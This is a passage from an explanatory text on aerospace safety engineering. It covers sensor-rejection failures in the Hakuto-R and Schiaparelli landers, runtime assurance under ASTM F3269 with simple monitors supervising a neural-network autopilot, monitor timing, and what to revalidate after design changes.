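Hakuto-R's software kept ignoring the rangefinder even as evidence built up that the rangefinder was right. After the jump, the readings presumably fell at roughly the rate that the inertial unit implied, as a working sensor's would. The lander also kept descending after its calculated altitude reached zero, when it should have touched the ground within seconds.

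Designers can make a rejection reversible by letting σ, the prediction's standard deviation, grow while the test rejects readings, since the prediction becomes less reliable without them. In the crater example, if σ grows by 5 m every second, it reaches 600 m after 100 seconds. The limit is then 3,000 m, and the test accepts the altimeter again. But it would also accept a broken altimeter reading 3,000 m too high.

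The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander, which crashed on Mars in 2016, shows the danger of readmitting a sensor too easily. Its software was also conventional. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the software had a badly wrong estimate of the lander's orientation. The radar and inertial measurements failed a consistency check for more than five seconds, but the software then used the radar anyway because the lander could not land without it. It combined the radar readings with the wrong orientation and calculated that the lander was below ground. Nothing on board tested whether a negative altitude was plausible. The lander released its parachute early, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and fell from about 3.7 km.

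The lander had no substitute for the radar, so using it was reasonable. The error was in the orientation estimate that the software used to interpret the readings. Before readmitting a rejected source, software should therefore check both sides of the disagreement against something independent, such as a terrain map or the fact that a vehicle still hanging from its parachute cannot be underground.

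### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can also monitor what the vehicle does instead of checking the model's output. In *runtime assurance*, a complex function such as a neural network flies the aircraft while a simpler, trusted monitor checks whether the aircraft is too close to a safety limit. If it is, a switch passes control to a trusted recovery function, which might level the wings and climb.

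The main standard for this is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to the design-time evidence that developers struggle to produce for a complex function. ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft, and its worked examples include an autopilot based on machine learning. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If that is level A, all three must meet level A, but the network itself can remain unproven.

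For every condition in which the network may operate, the designer must show that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and that a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for a condition, the designer must build it or forbid operation in that condition. The designer must also decide when to return control to the network. If control returns as soon as the aircraft is back inside the limit, it may switch rapidly between the network and the recovery function, so a sensible rule is to wait until the aircraft is well inside.

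The monitor must also act early enough. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 20 m/s and the recovery function can pull up at 5 m/s². Stopping the descent takes 40 m of height. If detection and switching take one second, they add 20 m, and if the altimeter may read 15 m too high, the monitor has to act by an indicated 75 m. If it acts only at 50 m, the aircraft may hit the ground even if the recovery function works perfectly.

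This arrangement can catch any error that pushes the aircraft towards a monitored limit, even a kind that nobody foresaw. It misses errors that look like normal flight, such as an approach at normal speed and angle to a taxiway that the network has mistaken for the runway. A monitor that prevents collisions with the ground is also hard to use during a landing, because the aircraft is supposed to reach the ground. The monitor needs the runway's location, and if that location comes from the same network, the monitor will be wrong too.

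### When there is nothing safe to switch to

The safety requirement for the self-parking car prohibits collisions with pedestrians while the car is moving, so the car can respond to any alarm by stopping. An aircraft on approach can usually climb away and try again. A robotic lander close to the surface can neither stop nor climb away, so its designers have to compare the risk of using a suspect output with the risk of the fallback.

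Suppose a lander's monitors performed like the three runway monitors combined, which rejected 41% of all outputs, though only 24% of the rejected ones were wrong. If any wrong output would destroy the lander, using a rejected output would carry a 24% chance of disaster. The lander should still use it if the only alternative is landing on a blindly chosen spot, with a 50% chance of disaster, but should reject it if it can divert to ground that an orbital map shows as smooth, with a 10% chance.

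The right response to an alarm also changes during the descent, so a fixed limit cannot suit every height. At 500 m there may be time to scan the ground again and make a new hazard map, so a false alarm wastes little more than some fuel. At 20 m there may be no better option than to continue, even after the same alarm.

### What has to be validated again

Hakuto-R was originally due to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace moved the site to Atlas Crater to get more benefit from the mission for itself and its customers. The company says it made the change after its critical design review, which it completed in February 2021. *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2023) dates the decision itself to February 2021, while *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* (Pultarova, 2023) dates it to several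 months before the December 2022 launch. The company's account is preferable, but the exact month matters less than the fact that the site changed after the review.

ispace ran numerous landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. A thousand more descents over a plain would have revealed nothing about the filter's response to a 3 km drop. One descent over an accurate map of the crater rim probably would have.

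Hakuto-R shows that a system may need to be validated again even when only its destination changes. To know what to repeat, a team needs a list of the assumptions behind each check. For a lander guided by a learned model, the list might include the following:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New landing site or approach path | Predictions that assume something about the ground, the range of lighting, and whether the fallback works there |
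| New camera or lens | Limits on picture statistics, and the model's stated uncertainty |
| Retrained network | Limits on internal values, the stated uncertainty, and the rates of missed errors and false alarms |
| Heavier vehicle or weaker engine | The height at which a recovery must begin, and which sites are within reach |

ASTM lists easier upgrades as a benefit of runtime assurance, because developers can change the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. That is plausible if the monitor checks only the aircraft's speed, height and position, which mean the same thing whichever network controls the aircraft. It is much less plausible if the monitor checks a network's internal values, because retraining can change what those values represent and make the monitor's old limits meaningless.
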